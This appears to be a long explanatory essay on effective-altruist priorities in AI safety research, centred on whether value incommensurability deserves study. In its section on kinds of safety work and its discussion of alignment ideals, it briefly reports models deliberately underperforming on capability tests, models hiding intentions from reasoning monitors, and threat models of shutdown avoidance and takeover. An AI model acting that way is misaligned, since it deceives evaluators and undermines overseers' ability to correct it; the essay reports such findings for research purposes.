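# How effective altruists prioritise AI alignment research, and where value incommensurability fits

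## Effective altruism, AI safety and the question of what to research

Some choices are between things so different that no common measure covers both, as when a court has to trade justice against efficiency, or a person's rights against a risk to others. In *Apples, Oranges, and AGI*, the legal scholar Allan McCay argues that AI systems may handle such choices badly. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at most mental work.) In his view, this weakness could slow the automation of some professional work, leave even very capable systems short of superintelligence, and make AI harder to align with human values. He posted the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and his intended readers included effective altruists who think about how to allocate research effort. The question for them is whether some of that effort should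 go to studying incommensurable options, meaning pairs in which neither option is better but the two are not equally good.

### Effective altruism and the case for putting AI first

Effective altruists try to find out how to do the most good with their money and working time, and then to act on the answer. Early groups, such as the charity evaluator GiveWell, looked mainly for the most cost-effective ways to help the world's poor. Others later made the case for helping animals and preventing global catastrophes. *Doing Prioritization Better*, a review of how effective altruists set priorities, reports that by 2025 most of the movement's main organisations worked within those three broad areas. Unlike most donors, effective altruists are willing to compare across such areas. In a comment on the review, one reader described the ordinary attitude as the belief that "different cause areas are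 incommensurable", so that donors pick a cause they feel strongly about and look for the best charity within it. Effective altruists rejected that attitude from the start. McCay's topic, incommensurability, is therefore relevant to a working assumption of the movement as well as to a possible defect in machines.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is among the most important moral tasks of the present, because future people matter and there could be enormously many of them. Longtermists usually argue from expected value, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Ben Yeoh gives an example in *Incommensurability and intransitivity in longtermism*. One programme would lift hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty within a generation. Another has a 0.1% chance of preventing human extinction. If a trillion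 people would live in the future that the second programme protects, its expected value is a billion lives, so it ranks higher. The example represents longtermist reasoning fairly, but Yeoh uses it to question that reasoning, since the calculation works only if both kinds of good can be measured on one scale.

An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or of some equally severe and permanent loss, such as humanity losing control of its future for good. A war that killed half the world's population and left the rest able to rebuild would be horrific, but not an existential catastrophe. Longtermists care a great deal about this difference because a civilisation that recovers can still have a long future. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on high-impact careers, counts an AI takeover as existential even if people survive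 it, because nobody could reverse it.

80,000 Hours has ranked AI first among the world's problems since 2016. It argues that companies will probably build systems that pursue long-term goals, because such systems would be worth a lot of money. In its view, a system with almost any long-term goal has some reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, and developers cannot yet reliably control which goals a system ends up with. Very capable systems might succeed in taking power, and competition may push people to deploy them without adequate safeguards. It also argues that few people work on the problem and that there is promising work for them to do.

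Each step is open to doubt, and estimates of the risk vary widely. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked reviewers how likely an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI was by 2070, and their answers ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Carlsmith's own estimate was 5%, which he later raised to above 10%. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3% on average, while superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, put it at 0.38%. These are personal judgements, and most of them predate the systems now in use. A longtermist can accept the superforecasters' figure and still think the risk deserves a lot of work, because even a small chance of such an enormous loss is a large expected loss. To rank AI above engineered pandemics or nuclear war, they must also think that the AI risk is larger or easier to reduce.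 80,000 Hours claims that AI is the most likely source of existential catastrophe among the threats it has reviewed. Someone with no special concern for the far future could reach the same ranking if they expected the danger within the lifetimes of people already born.

### Which decision McCay's question belongs to

A donor who accepts all this has decided to put AI ahead of other causes, but she still has to choose a kind of AI safety work, such as tests of dangerous abilities or research on AI's values, and then a particular project. McCay's question is about which kind of work to choose. Someone can agree that AI comes first and still think that studying incommensurability would waste a researcher's year, or can think the subject important but find a particular proposal for studying it poor.

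Effective altruists have no settled way to classify the middle decision. *Doing Prioritization Better* separates ranking causes from ranking interventions, either within one cause or across several. By its rough count, ten organisations had about 198 full-time positions (89%) devoted to rankings within a single cause, about 20 (9%) to ranking causes and about 4 (2%) to comparing interventions across causes. A commenter pointed out that such a count depends on how broadly a cause is defined. Comparing AI welfare with AI-driven persuasion happens within a cause if AI is a single cause, but is a ranking of causes if each counts as its own. A reply on the post's behalf said that the method of assessment matters as well as the label, because people judge a broad area by its general features but can estimate the costs of a particular intervention in detail.

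Most kinds of AI safety work are broad areas in this sense. Nobody has a cost-per-life-saved figure for interpretability, for example, so people fall back on criteria like those that 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* applies to whole problems: how big, how solvable and how neglected they are.

### The competing kinds of work

Six kinds of work account for most of what a funder or a researcher would be choosing among.

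- Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do seriously harmful things, such as copying itself to other computers without permission. One difficulty is that models may hold back: Apollo Research, which runs such tests, found evidence that some leading models did worse at maths when they had reason to think that a high score would lead developers to remove the ability.
- Oversight research looks for ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot fully check. In one method two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge; in another, a monitor reads the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts.
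- Interpretability researchers study the inside of a neural network to find out how it arrives at its outputs and what produces dangerous behaviour.
- Security work protects a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it the model it is, from thieves and from a model that might try to copy itself out.
- Governance covers the rules around the technology, from companies' own safety policies to liability law, control of computing power and treaties.
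- Research on which values AI should have asks what a system ought to aim at and what character it ought to show. Some of it is practical, like the written "constitution" of rules that Anthropic uses in training its Claude models. Some is more basic: the speaker in *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, begins with what developers mean by "values" in the first place.

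Incommensurability research is work on whether and how AI systems should recognise, represent and handle incommensurable options. It belongs mostly to the last kind, but it overlaps with evaluation because McCay wants a test of how well models handle these options.

Effective altruists disagree about how much of their effort should go beyond the established technical work. The philosopher Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, argues in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that people moving into neglected AI-related areas are generally more valuable at present than additional people in technical safety or safety governance. He counts five areas that the movement currently prioritises and offers an illustrative list of sixteen, including AI character, AI welfare and the risk of AI-enabled coups. His reasoning is largely about which work people will do anyway. Technical safety has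 fellowships to train newcomers, and some employers offer starting pay of around a million dollars a year, including equity, while several of the other areas offer newcomers almost no way to enter. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* records a similar shift, with AI-enabled power grabs now near the top of the list.

MacAskill grants that his main arguments may look very weak to someone who thinks an AI takeover is highly probable, because little else matters to that person. The same disagreement is relevant to McCay's proposal. Incommensurability is not on MacAskill's list, and the closest topic on it is AI character. His argument gives a reason to look at neglected questions about values, but a further argument is needed to show that incommensurability deserves the effort more than the others do. He also warns that the new areas cannot take on many people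 yet, since most of the organisations that would employ them do not exist.

### What "alignment" means

McCay says that incommensurability makes alignment harder, but "alignment" can mean either intent alignment or value alignment. Intent alignment is getting an AI system to try to do what its operators want. Value alignment is getting it to act on values that are worth acting on, which may require more. A recommendation system that maximises clicks as its designers intended, but leaves its users addicted or polarised, is intent-aligned without being value-aligned.

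Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) divide the field differently, by what each group of researchers is trying to align and with what. Their position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, identifies three ideals.

| Ideal | What researchers try to align | The standard it should meet |
|---|---|---|
| Task Reliability | Measurable behaviour on particular tasks | The developer's intentions |
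| Social Judiciousness | AI systems at work in real social settings | Some moral or social standard from outside |
| Takeover Avoidance | The goals of future, very capable systems | Goals that do not lead to a takeover |

Task Reliability is close to intent alignment, but it depends on results. A system that tries to do what its user wants and makes a mistake is aligned in intent, yet it falls short on Task Reliability. Social Judiciousness is the closest of the three to value alignment, though its adherents focus on harms that AI might cause or worsen and say less about what a good system would aim to achieve.

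The paper's main claim is that work which serves one ideal can damage another. For example, researchers worried about misinformation want to reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods with confidence. Those worried about AI takeover may object, because the same improvement can make a system more competent in general, which would make a system with bad goals better able to deceive its supervisors. In a second case, training a model to keep objectionable thoughts out of the written reasoning that monitors read makes its output look better, but OpenAI researchers found that it can teach the model to hide its intentions while it continues to misbehave.

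The second case is stronger because an experiment supports it. The first is still a conjecture. Jha and colleagues leave for future study how often reducing hallucination actually increases abilities useful for scheming. They also concede that some projects help on every count. For example, filtering dangerous or biased material out of training data may serve both Social Judiciousness and Takeover Avoidance with little loss of usefulness. They have shown that the ideals can conflict, but nobody yet knows how often they do.

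Even occasional conflict matters to someone dividing a research budget, because "alignment research" is not a single good that they can simply fund more of. The conflict also matters for incommensurability research. A system that became better at spotting hard trade-offs might serve its users and society well, but it would also be more competent, and a researcher who mainly fears takeover could reasonably ask what the project does to prevent it.

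### How little effective altruists have written about it

The direct debate is very small. On the Effective Altruism Forum, it seems to consist of two posts by McCay and one substantive comment, though there could be more in threads with unrelated titles. The comment, on McCay's first post, *Apples, Oranges, and AGI*, is from a reader who finds incommensurability implausible, at least as something to act on, and gives two reasons for setting it aside in practice. McCay's second post, *An incommensurability benchmark*, followed in 2026. It discusses Anthropic's remark that people still have an advantage over AI in research judgement, including choosing which problems matter. McCay observes that this choice may involve incommensurable values and asks readers what a good test of how models handle them would look like. Nobody had answered in the comments.

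Other posts touch on the subject. *How to make hard choices* introduces a podcast with the philosopher Ruth Chang, who holds that some options are neither better than, worse than nor equal to each other. It says her view could matter a good deal for AI alignment but doesn't elaborate. The longest treatments on the Forum are about ethics in general. Yeoh's essay uses the idea to argue against longtermism, and *Incomparability implies nihilism*, by the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, argues that if any goods within human influence were incomparable, nothing anyone did would be good or bad. On LessWrong, a related forum, *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF* applies Chang's distinctions to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. It objects to scoring helpfulness and harmfulness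 separately and then trading one score against the other. In the only reply, a reader doubted that any major developer does exactly that.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents that pursue several objectives by optimising are structurally unable to identify incommensurability. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes the common assumption that preferences adequately represent a person's values, and includes incommensurable values among the things this assumption leaves out.

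Incommensurability is absent from the Forum, but the public record is too thin to show whether effective altruists considered it privately and passed over it or never considered it. MacAskill says that most of the movement's analysis of AI now happens in person, in private chat channels or in unpublished documents, and that very few people are looking for new areas to work on at all.

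## What makes options incommensurable

During the German occupation of France, a student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre had to choose between trying to reach Britain to join the Free French Forces and staying with his mother, who badly needed him. Many philosophers think that neither option was better than the other, and that the two were not equally good either.

If they are right, the student's options were incommensurable. Incommensurable options violate completeness, the axiom that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Completeness looks obvious if value works like length, since for any two sticks, either one is longer or they are the same length. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, a 2022 collection of papers, observe that weight and age behave the same way, so it would be surprising if "better" did not.

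The usual reason for denying that the student faced a tie is the small improvement test. If two options are equally good, anything better than one is also better than the other, so even a slight improvement to either should settle the choice. The test uses a small improvement because a large one might settle the choice even if the options were not equal. If the student learned that he could contribute slightly more to the fight than he had thought, Wang expects that he would still have no preference, in which case the options were never equal. Andersson and Herlitz give the lighter example of choosing between a week in Iceland and a week in Seoul, where a better meal on the flight to Reykjavik would hardly decide the matter.

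The test can only rule out that the two options are equally good. It assumes that neither is better, and that improving one doesn't make it better than the other. Someone who can't see which option is better may have missed something, and much of the philosophical dispute is about how far to trust judgements that neither is better.

### A worked example

Suppose one unit of value 2 is worth between 0.5 and 2 units of value 1, and no rate in that range is uniquely correct. Option A gives 10 units of value 1. Option B gives 4 units of each value, so at a rate of *r* it is worth 4 + 4*r* units of value 1, which ranges from 6 to 12.

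| Rate | Worth of B | A gives 10 | A gives 11 | A gives 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | A better | A better | A better |
| 1 | 8 | A better | A better | A better |
| 1.5 | 10 | Equal | A better | A better |
| 2 | 12 | B better | B better | A better |

With A at 10, some acceptable exchange rates between the two values favour A and others favour B, so neither option is better. This remains true when A rises to 11, because B is still better at a rate of 2. If 1.5 were the only correct rate, A and B would tie with A at 10, and A would be better at 11. With A at 13, A is better at every acceptable rate, so the choice is no longer hard, although the two values still have no fixed exchange rate.

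Options have to be compared at each rate, because their ranges can overlap even when one option is better at every rate. For example, an option C that gives 5 units of each value is worth 7.5 to 15. This overlaps with B's range of 6 to 12, but C gives more of both values and so beats B at every rate. The ranges are enough to compare A and B only because A is worth 10 at every rate, which falls between B's 6 and 12.

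### Four things that look similar

A choice can be hard because the facts are missing. A health ministry that has to buy one of two vaccines before the trials finish may have no idea which is better, but it will find out from the results. Wang imagines Sartre's student knowing exactly what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare, and intuitively his choice is still hard. The real student also lacked facts, since he could not know whether he would even get to Britain. Most real choices are mixed in this way, so deciding whether any incommensurability would remain once the facts were known usually means judging an imaginary case.

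Moral uncertainty means not knowing which moral view is correct. A donor might be unsure whether a hen's suffering matters as much as a person's. If it does, she should pay for a campaign against battery cages, and if it matters far less, she should buy malaria nets. Each view ranks her options, but she doesn't know which view to believe. Philosophers have proposed special rules for choosing in this situation. Someone facing A and B could instead be certain of her moral view, and the view itself could allow every rate from 0.5 to 2.

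Incommensurability also doesn't require disagreement. Two members of a hospital board might compare A and B, one convinced that the rate is 0.5 and the other that it is 2. The first ranks A higher, by 10 to 6, and the second ranks B higher, by 12 to 10. They disagree, but neither finds the options incommensurable. Wang describes the reverse case, in which a group of ethicists are certain, and unanimous, that no single set of weights is correct. The options are still incommensurable, even though the ethicists agree.

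Equality is the easiest relation to confuse with incommensurability, because in both cases a person may be willing to take either option. Wang compares a bundle of three apples and four oranges with a bundle of one apple and seven oranges. A shopper can be indifferent between them even though apples and oranges are different things. If she is, adding an orange to one bundle should make her prefer it. If she still has no preference, she was not indifferent. Watching her choose once would not show whether she was indifferent.

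### Is there a hidden answer?

Philosophers who accept all these distinctions still disagree about how to explain the remaining case, and this matters in practice. If there is a correct rate that nobody has found, it makes sense to keep looking for it. If there isn't, more research into the options will never rank them.

Epistemicists hold that there is an exact answer but people don't know it. In the example, one rate between 0.5 and 2 is correct. If it is 1.37, A is better than B, even if no one can tell. Wang calls this a minority position, but his case of the student with perfect foresight doesn't refute it. An epistemicist can say that the student knows all the facts about his options and still doesn't know how much each consideration weighs. On this view, the small improvement test shows only that people fail to see that the improved option is better.

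A stronger objection is that nothing seems able to make 1.37 correct rather than 1.38. When people don't know a length, there is an object to measure. Andersson and Herlitz point out that neither studying the options nor consulting experts would show whether duties to one's country outweigh duties to one's mother. An epistemicist can consistently reply that some truths are unknowable, but must then believe in an exact exchange rate between the two duties without explaining what makes it correct.

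### Vagueness

John Broome agrees that there is no hidden number. In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's book, he argues that "better" is vague, much as "redder" is. If we compare a reddish orange with a series of colours running from pure red to bluish purple, the colours at the red end are definitely redder than the orange and those at the purple end definitely are not. For some colours in between, it is indeterminate whether they are redder. We can make the word precise by drawing a line somewhere among these borderline colours. Broome, following a standard theory of vagueness, calls each way of doing so a sharpening. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening.

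In the example, each rate from 0.5 to 2 is a sharpening of "better". On every sharpening, A is better, B is better or they are equal. Completeness is therefore preserved, because it is definitely true that one of these three relations holds, even though it is indefinite which one. Broome calls two options "incommensurate" when neither is *definitely* better and they are not *definitely* equal. He denies that any two options are incommensurable in the strict sense, where neither is better and they are not equal.

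Broome used to rest this on the collapsing principle. Roughly, if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is no better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. Luke Elson found a counterexample. He likes to holiday in large countries and otherwise doesn't care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is therefore definitely not a better destination than France, but it is not definite that France is no better than Ireland, so the principle implies that France is definitely better. But France could be definitely better only if it were definitely large, which it is not. Broome now concedes that the principle is not always true. The vagueness view does not need the principle, and Elson defends the view on other grounds in *Incommensurability as vagueness* (2017).

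In Broome's newer argument, the student chooses twice. On Monday he can stay with his mother or take a fairly safe route to Britain, and he stays. By Tuesday the safe route has closed, but he is offered a riskier one and takes it. Neither choice looks wrong on its own, yet he ends up on the risky route when he could have taken the safe one. If "better" is merely vague, Broome can explain what went wrong. However we make "better" precise, either the safe route was better than staying or staying was better than the risky route, so one of the two choices was definitely a mistake, even if we can't say which. He argues that someone who thinks the options are strictly incommensurable has no equally good explanation, because on that view both choices were permissible.

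Ruth Chang, in the next chapter of the same book, denies that there is anything to explain. In her example, a person chooses a career in interior design over one in investment banking, then switches to the same banking career without the annual bonus, and so loses the bonus by changing direction. Chang thinks people can rationally do this, and that hard choices are exactly when they may. Broome and Chang have opposite intuitions about the same pattern of choice, and more examples of it will not help much if a reader shares neither.

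Chang's other objection does not depend on those intuitions. When a word is vague, people can settle a borderline case by decree. If it is unclear whether Jason Statham counts as bald, they can agree to call him bald, and there is nothing left to find out. But if someone decrees that banking is a better career than design, the question of how the two careers compare remains open. A defender of vagueness might answer that evaluative words are special and that decrees cannot settle questions about them. Chang replies that vagueness would then no longer contribute to the explanation. This seems to be the most serious difficulty for Broome's view, which has the advantage of needing no new relation between options.

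### Several permissible rankings

Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, start from what people ought to prefer. One option is better than another if everyone ought to prefer it, meaning that it is higher in every permissible ranking. Two options are incommensurable if permissible rankings order them differently. In the example, each rate from 0.5 to 2 gives one permissible ranking, and A at 10 is not better than B because some of those rankings put B on top. Rabinowicz first proposed this idea in *Value Relations*, after rejecting an earlier attempt to model values as intervals of permissible preference strength.

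Hájek and Rabinowicz add that incommensurability comes in degrees. It is hard to say whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. It is a little easier to favour Einstein over Chopin, easier still over Schumann, and he was clearly a greater genius than Salieri. They measure the degree by the share of permissible rankings that agree, and call an option "almost better" if nearly all of them rank it higher. However, this share depends on how the rates are expressed. If the rates in the example are spread evenly from 0.5 to 2, A at 10 ranks higher in two-thirds of them. If the same rates are expressed as units of value 2 per unit of value 1, they still range from 0.5 to 2, but A ranks higher in eight-ninths of that range. Hájek and Rabinowicz let some rankings count for more than others, and choose the weights to fit value judgements that people already accept. The resulting degree therefore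 summarises those judgements and can't be used as independent evidence for them.

Unlike "better", "almost better" is not transitive. With four options and three permissible rankings, each option after the first can beat the one before it in two of the rankings, while option 1 beats option 4 in all three. Hájek and Rabinowicz use this to resist the "repugnant conclusion" that some vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. The argument for that conclusion relies on a series of apparent improvements, and some of the steps may be only almost improvements. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, reply that the proposal avoids the conclusion but has serious drawbacks. They are criticising this application, and one could agree with them while keeping the account of A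 and B.

A more basic worry is that a defender of vagueness can adopt the whole model by calling each permissible ranking a sharpening. The arithmetic stays the same, but completeness comes out true. Hájek and Rabinowicz admit that they cannot settle which reading is right. They prefer their own mainly because they already define "better" in terms of what people ought to prefer, and a reader who rejects that definition has less reason to follow them. A model can also include both vagueness and incommensurability, as *Incommensurability and Vagueness* shows. In the example, the limits of 0.5 and 2 would then themselves be vague.

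Cian Dorr, Jake Nebel and Jake Zuehl draw on linguistics to argue that every comparative in natural language, including "better", ranks every pair. Hájek and Rabinowicz also answer this challenge, by imagining a society in which people rank above their descendants and equal only to those with the same ancestors. Two cousins in that society are neither higher, lower nor equal in rank, and nothing about this is vague. The example shows that a comparative can leave some pairs unranked, but not that "better" does.

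### Parity and incomparability

All the views so far allow at most three ways for one option to compare with another. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) argues for a fourth, in which options are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal. According to Andersson and Herlitz, she describes the difference between such options as having a size but favouring neither.

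Parity competes with incomparability, the absence of any positive relation between two options. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whose work in the 1980s set the terms of the current debate, took the small improvement test to reveal incomparability. Chang disputes this with the chaining argument, which starts with a good poet and a terrible novelist, who are comparable because the poet is better. Chang then imagines the novelist improving in tiny steps, each in a single respect, until neither is better and they are not equal. Chang's premise is that no such step could make a comparable pair incomparable. The poet and the good novelist must therefore still be comparable, and since none of the three usual relations holds between them, a fourth must.

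Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument trades on the vagueness of "is comparable with". By the same reasoning, removing one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, so a single grain is a heap. Everyone rejects that conclusion, and the chaining argument may fail for the same reason. According to Elson, Chang anticipates the danger but blocks only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine her argument. If he is right, parity may still exist, but this argument doesn't establish it. Chang has offered other arguments for parity. In *Parity, interval value, and choice* she argues that it has a role in practical reasoning that neither incomparability nor the three usual relations can play. She also gives a proof that assigning each item an interval of value cannot represent parity, so on her view being on a par is not the same as having overlapping ranges of worth.

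### Why the word has several meanings

The term comes from geometry. The Pythagoreans discovered that no unit of length goes a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. The two lengths are incommensurable, yet the diagonal is longer. Chang uses the term in a similar way. For her, two things are incommensurable if no scale of units can measure both, but they may still be comparable. She describes pairs like A and B as "on a par" instead.

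McCay uses "incommensurable" to describe values or considerations, not options. Legal and political theorists often do the same, following Isaiah Berlin, who suggested in 1958 that different kinds of liberty might be incommensurable values. Raz moved the discussion from values to options. Wang follows Raz because he works with the axioms of decision theory, and one of them, completeness, is a claim about options. Wang counts Chang's cases of parity as incommensurable, along with other cases. He thinks it is entirely appropriate to toss a coin to choose between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but he expects Chang to find something wrong with doing so.

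Values are incommensurable, in the sense used here, when they share no unit in which amounts of each can be exactly compared. Such values do not always produce incommensurable options, as A at 13 shows. The LessWrong post *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF* quotes Chang's example of justice and mercy. Even if those two values are incommensurable, a state policy of proportionate punishment does more for the state's legitimacy than a traffic warden's kindness in not writing a parking ticket.

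McCay's argument therefore needs a further step, which his wording makes easy to miss. He has to show that an AI system would face incommensurable options, not just incommensurable values, and that requires checking whether every acceptable way of weighing the particular options gives the same answer. A court can rank a brief search that prevents a massacre above doing nothing, even though a person's rights and the safety of others may well have no common unit.

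## Why incommensurability might matter for AI safety

McCay took the idea from David Hodgson, an Australian judge of appeal who also wrote philosophy. Hodgson speculated that consciousness and a form of free will evolved because they helped our ancestors choose well between different kinds of things, such as duty and desire. McCay (2019) applied this to jobs in *Can consciousness and free will help us compete with robots?* The historian Yuval Noah Harari had warned that algorithms might one day outdo people at everything employers pay for. McCay answered that an architect has to weigh a building's beauty against its strength without a common metric, and that a machine without consciousness might struggle to do this.

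In 2025 McCay extended the argument to AI safety in *Apples and oranges: AI's incommensurability problem*, a short article in the journal *AI & Society*. Two of its three claims, about the automation of work and about superintelligence, are predictions about ability, so they can be partly tested against the record of AI systems up to late 2026. The third is about alignment, and in his Forum summary McCay mostly asks how to align an agent that must choose between outcomes it can't compare on a shared scale. Goodman, Chang and above all Wang, rather than McCay, provide the arguments on this point.

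### Law and "superishintelligence"

McCay's fullest legal example is sentencing. In *Apples, oranges and interdisciplinary teams*, a 2024 LSJ article for Australian lawyers, he points out that a judge must weigh an offender's moral culpability against the protection of the community, and asks how many units of one are worth a unit of the other. He accepts that developers could avoid the question by having a system copy judges' past sentences, but he expects this to work less well in novel cases, where a person might still have to judge.

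That claim is narrower than it first appears, because many sentencing decisions are neither novel nor hard. If every acceptable weighing of culpability and protection puts a murderer in prison for years, a system doesn't need a common unit to rule out a fine. Much legal work involves no such weighing. Avery (2026), in *“Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, describes a Court of Appeal judge who asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law for a paragraph he was about to write. He already knew the answer and used the software only to help with drafting.

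It is still unclear whether AI systems will take over the rest. Early in 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, predicted human-level performance on most or all professional tasks, including law, within 12 to 18 months. In a reply discussed by Mind Matters (2026), the economist Gary Smith doubts this because language models invent case law and are bad at estimating probabilities. Justin Curl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect slow change for another reason. Roblog's *AI won't automatically make legal services cheaper* (2026) reports that Kapoor and Narayanan think AI's effect depends on how it spreads through institutions, not on what it can do in isolation. Cox (2026) attributes the lingering unease about automated legal decisions to normative uncertainty, which means not knowing what an ideal judge ought to do.

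These explanations don't depend on incommensurability. If law still employs as many people in ten years, invented citations or slow-moving courts might be the reason, so McCay's claim would be no better supported than it is now. A fairer test would compare a system's performance on novel cases that depend on incommensurable considerations with its performance on equally novel cases that don't.

McCay uses "superishintelligence" to describe a system that excels at some mental work but can't rationally resolve conflicts between incommensurable values. The AI systems of late 2026 are uneven in roughly this way. They do some kinds of mathematics and programming better than nearly all specialists, but Anthropic says people are still better at choosing which research problems matter. Anthropic adds "for now", though, and McCay allows in *An incommensurability benchmark* that models might get better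 at novel choices of this kind. A model may also choose research problems badly simply because it is poor at predicting which ones will yield results.

It is hard to say what such a system would be failing at. If neither option is better, no answer is correct, and a person who deliberates for a week can't be more accurate than a machine that picks at once. Hodgson thought that conscious people respond rationally to these choices, but to show that people choose *better*, McCay needs to say what choosing well involves. A "superish" system that never learned to balance beauty against cost could still be dangerous, for example by breaking into computer networks or deceiving its supervisors.

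### How the argument about machines began

The claim that AI leaves no room for hard choices goes back to Goodman's *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He starts from Chang's view that some options are on a par. Machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces the good and bad features of a result to one number so that a computer can rank results. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the number is a reward. The computer scientist Rich Sutton proposed the "reward hypothesis", that all goals amount to maximising the expected total of this reward. Goodman objects that one number is always greater than, less than or equal to another, so numbers can't represent options on a par. He concludes that AI cannot resolve hard choices and that people shouldn't ask it to.

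Goodman makes the same point against Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who proposes that a machine should start out unsure what people value and learn it from their choices. Following Chang, Goodman holds that people facing options on a par create some of their reasons by committing to one. There may therefore be no settled preference for the machine to discover before they choose.

Goodman's conclusion is stronger than his premises support. An objective function ranks a system's outputs, which need not be the options the user is choosing between. Suppose a user asks whether to have apple pie or lemon sorbet. Developers could give the highest score to the reply that neither is better and the choice is hers. A system trained this way would maximise a single number without ranking the two desserts. The developers would have to know which choices deserve that reply, but this is a serious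 practical problem rather than a limit on what a numerical objective can represent.

Goodman's main example is a hiring algorithm that has to treat men and women fairly. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness, and he cites a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that three attractive conditions are in general incompatible. He infers that some definitions of fairness are on a par. The proof doesn't show this, because two conditions can be incompatible even if one matters more. Goodman has better evidence: well-informed people continue to disagree about fairness, though an epistemicist would say that their question has a hidden answer.

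In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) focus more on the people who build AI systems than on the systems themselves. Developers decide which features of the world a system will register, what it will optimise and how others can oversee it. Dobbe and his co-authors treat these decisions as political because the people affected have different interests and unequal power, whereas Chang wrote about a single person or authority. They criticise work on value alignment, including work motivated by existential risk, for assuming that human values already have a definite structure that a machine could learn by observing behaviour. They want developers to set up channels through which those affected can object. On this view, a hard choice can go wrong even if the developers pick a defensible weight, because the people affected should have had a say in it.

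In her 2024 chapter *Human in the Loop!*, Chang accepts that machines will make more and more choices for people and asks how to make them safe. She argues that they must be able to recognise hard choices, because it is never intrinsically permissible to settle one by tossing a coin. By "intrinsically" she means because of how the options compare, not for outside reasons such as saving time. She would allow a coin toss if the options were merely uncertain, incomparable or vague. So in her view, a design that can handle uncertainty can't necessarily handle parity.

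Wang thinks Goodman and Chang raised an important question but were too imprecise about the technology. Neither discusses advanced language models, and Goodman could not have, because he wrote before ChatGPT. Wang also objects that Chang assumes without argument that a machine must recognise hard choices if it is to choose for people.

### Wang's identification problem

Wang asks what an AI agent computes when it pursues several goals at once. The usual method is scalarisation, which gives each goal a weight and combines them into one number. The planning software in a self-driving car, for example, scores each possible path for safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use, then takes the path with the best weighted total. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios. According to Wang, nobody claims that the resulting weights are a defensible moral judgement about how to spread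 risk.

Any such total presupposes completeness, since two totals are either equal or one is higher. It also rules out the pattern that the small improvement test looks for. If two options have equal totals, any improvement to one raises its total, so it ranks above the other.

The main alternative, which needs no weights, is to look for a Pareto front, the set of options that cannot be improved on one objective without a loss on another. Wang objects that this method returns the same answer whether two options are incommensurable, they are equal, or one is clearly better. The worked example from the previous section shows why. Option B gives 4 units of each of two values, and option A gives only value 1.

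| Amount of value 1 in A | Acceptable rates | True relation | Weighted total at a rate of 1.5 | Pareto front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 to 2 | Incommensurable | Equal | A and B |
| 10 | 1.5 only | Equal | Equal | A and B |
| 13 | 0.5 to 2 | A better | A better | A and B |

A always gives more of value 1 and B more of value 2, so both stay on the Pareto front. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. The cake scores higher on one objective, so a Pareto method does not rule it out.

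Engineers don't expect a Pareto front to determine the final choice. Wang describes a study by Bertsimas and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers in the United States. Sharing organs over longer distances gives the sickest patients fairer access but requires longer transport. The researchers worked out which policies were on the front for deaths, regional inequality, transport distance and the severity of the cases treated, and left the choice among them to the policy community. Wang objects that no later step in the usual process can detect whether such a choice is hard. Once someone has chosen a policy, the software ranks patients by a fixed rule.

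Wang concludes that agents designed as optimisers are structurally unable to identify incommensurability. This is true of the standard designs, but developers could change them. An agent that stored a range of rates from 0.5 to 2 instead of a single rate could compare A and B at both ends. With A at 10, A would come out ahead at one end and B at the other, and the agent could report that the choice was hard. Wang suggests a similar design. People would still have to supply the right range, which may be no easier than supplying a weight.

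A simpler way to detect a hard choice might be to check whether the agent spreads its probabilities evenly over possible actions, which reinforcement learning researchers measure. Wang rejects this because an agent can also spread its probabilities evenly when it lacks information or when the options are equal.

### Do language models fit the argument?

Wang partly grants that language models are a difficult case for the argument about optimisers. It may not apply to them because they predict text one piece at a time. If someone asks a good model whether to go to Lisbon or Barcelona, it can reply that the choice is hard and explain what each city has in its favour, without computing a weighted total of sunshine and architecture.

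Wang replies that such a model only plays the part of someone who chooses, and that it has no objective of its own to drink good wine or save money, so he builds his case on cars and organ allocation. He adds that no study has shown that a language model can identify incommensurability. Economic experiments on models assume that the model either prefers one option or is indifferent, and studies of moral dilemmas look at conflicts between principles, which can arise even when one option is clearly better.

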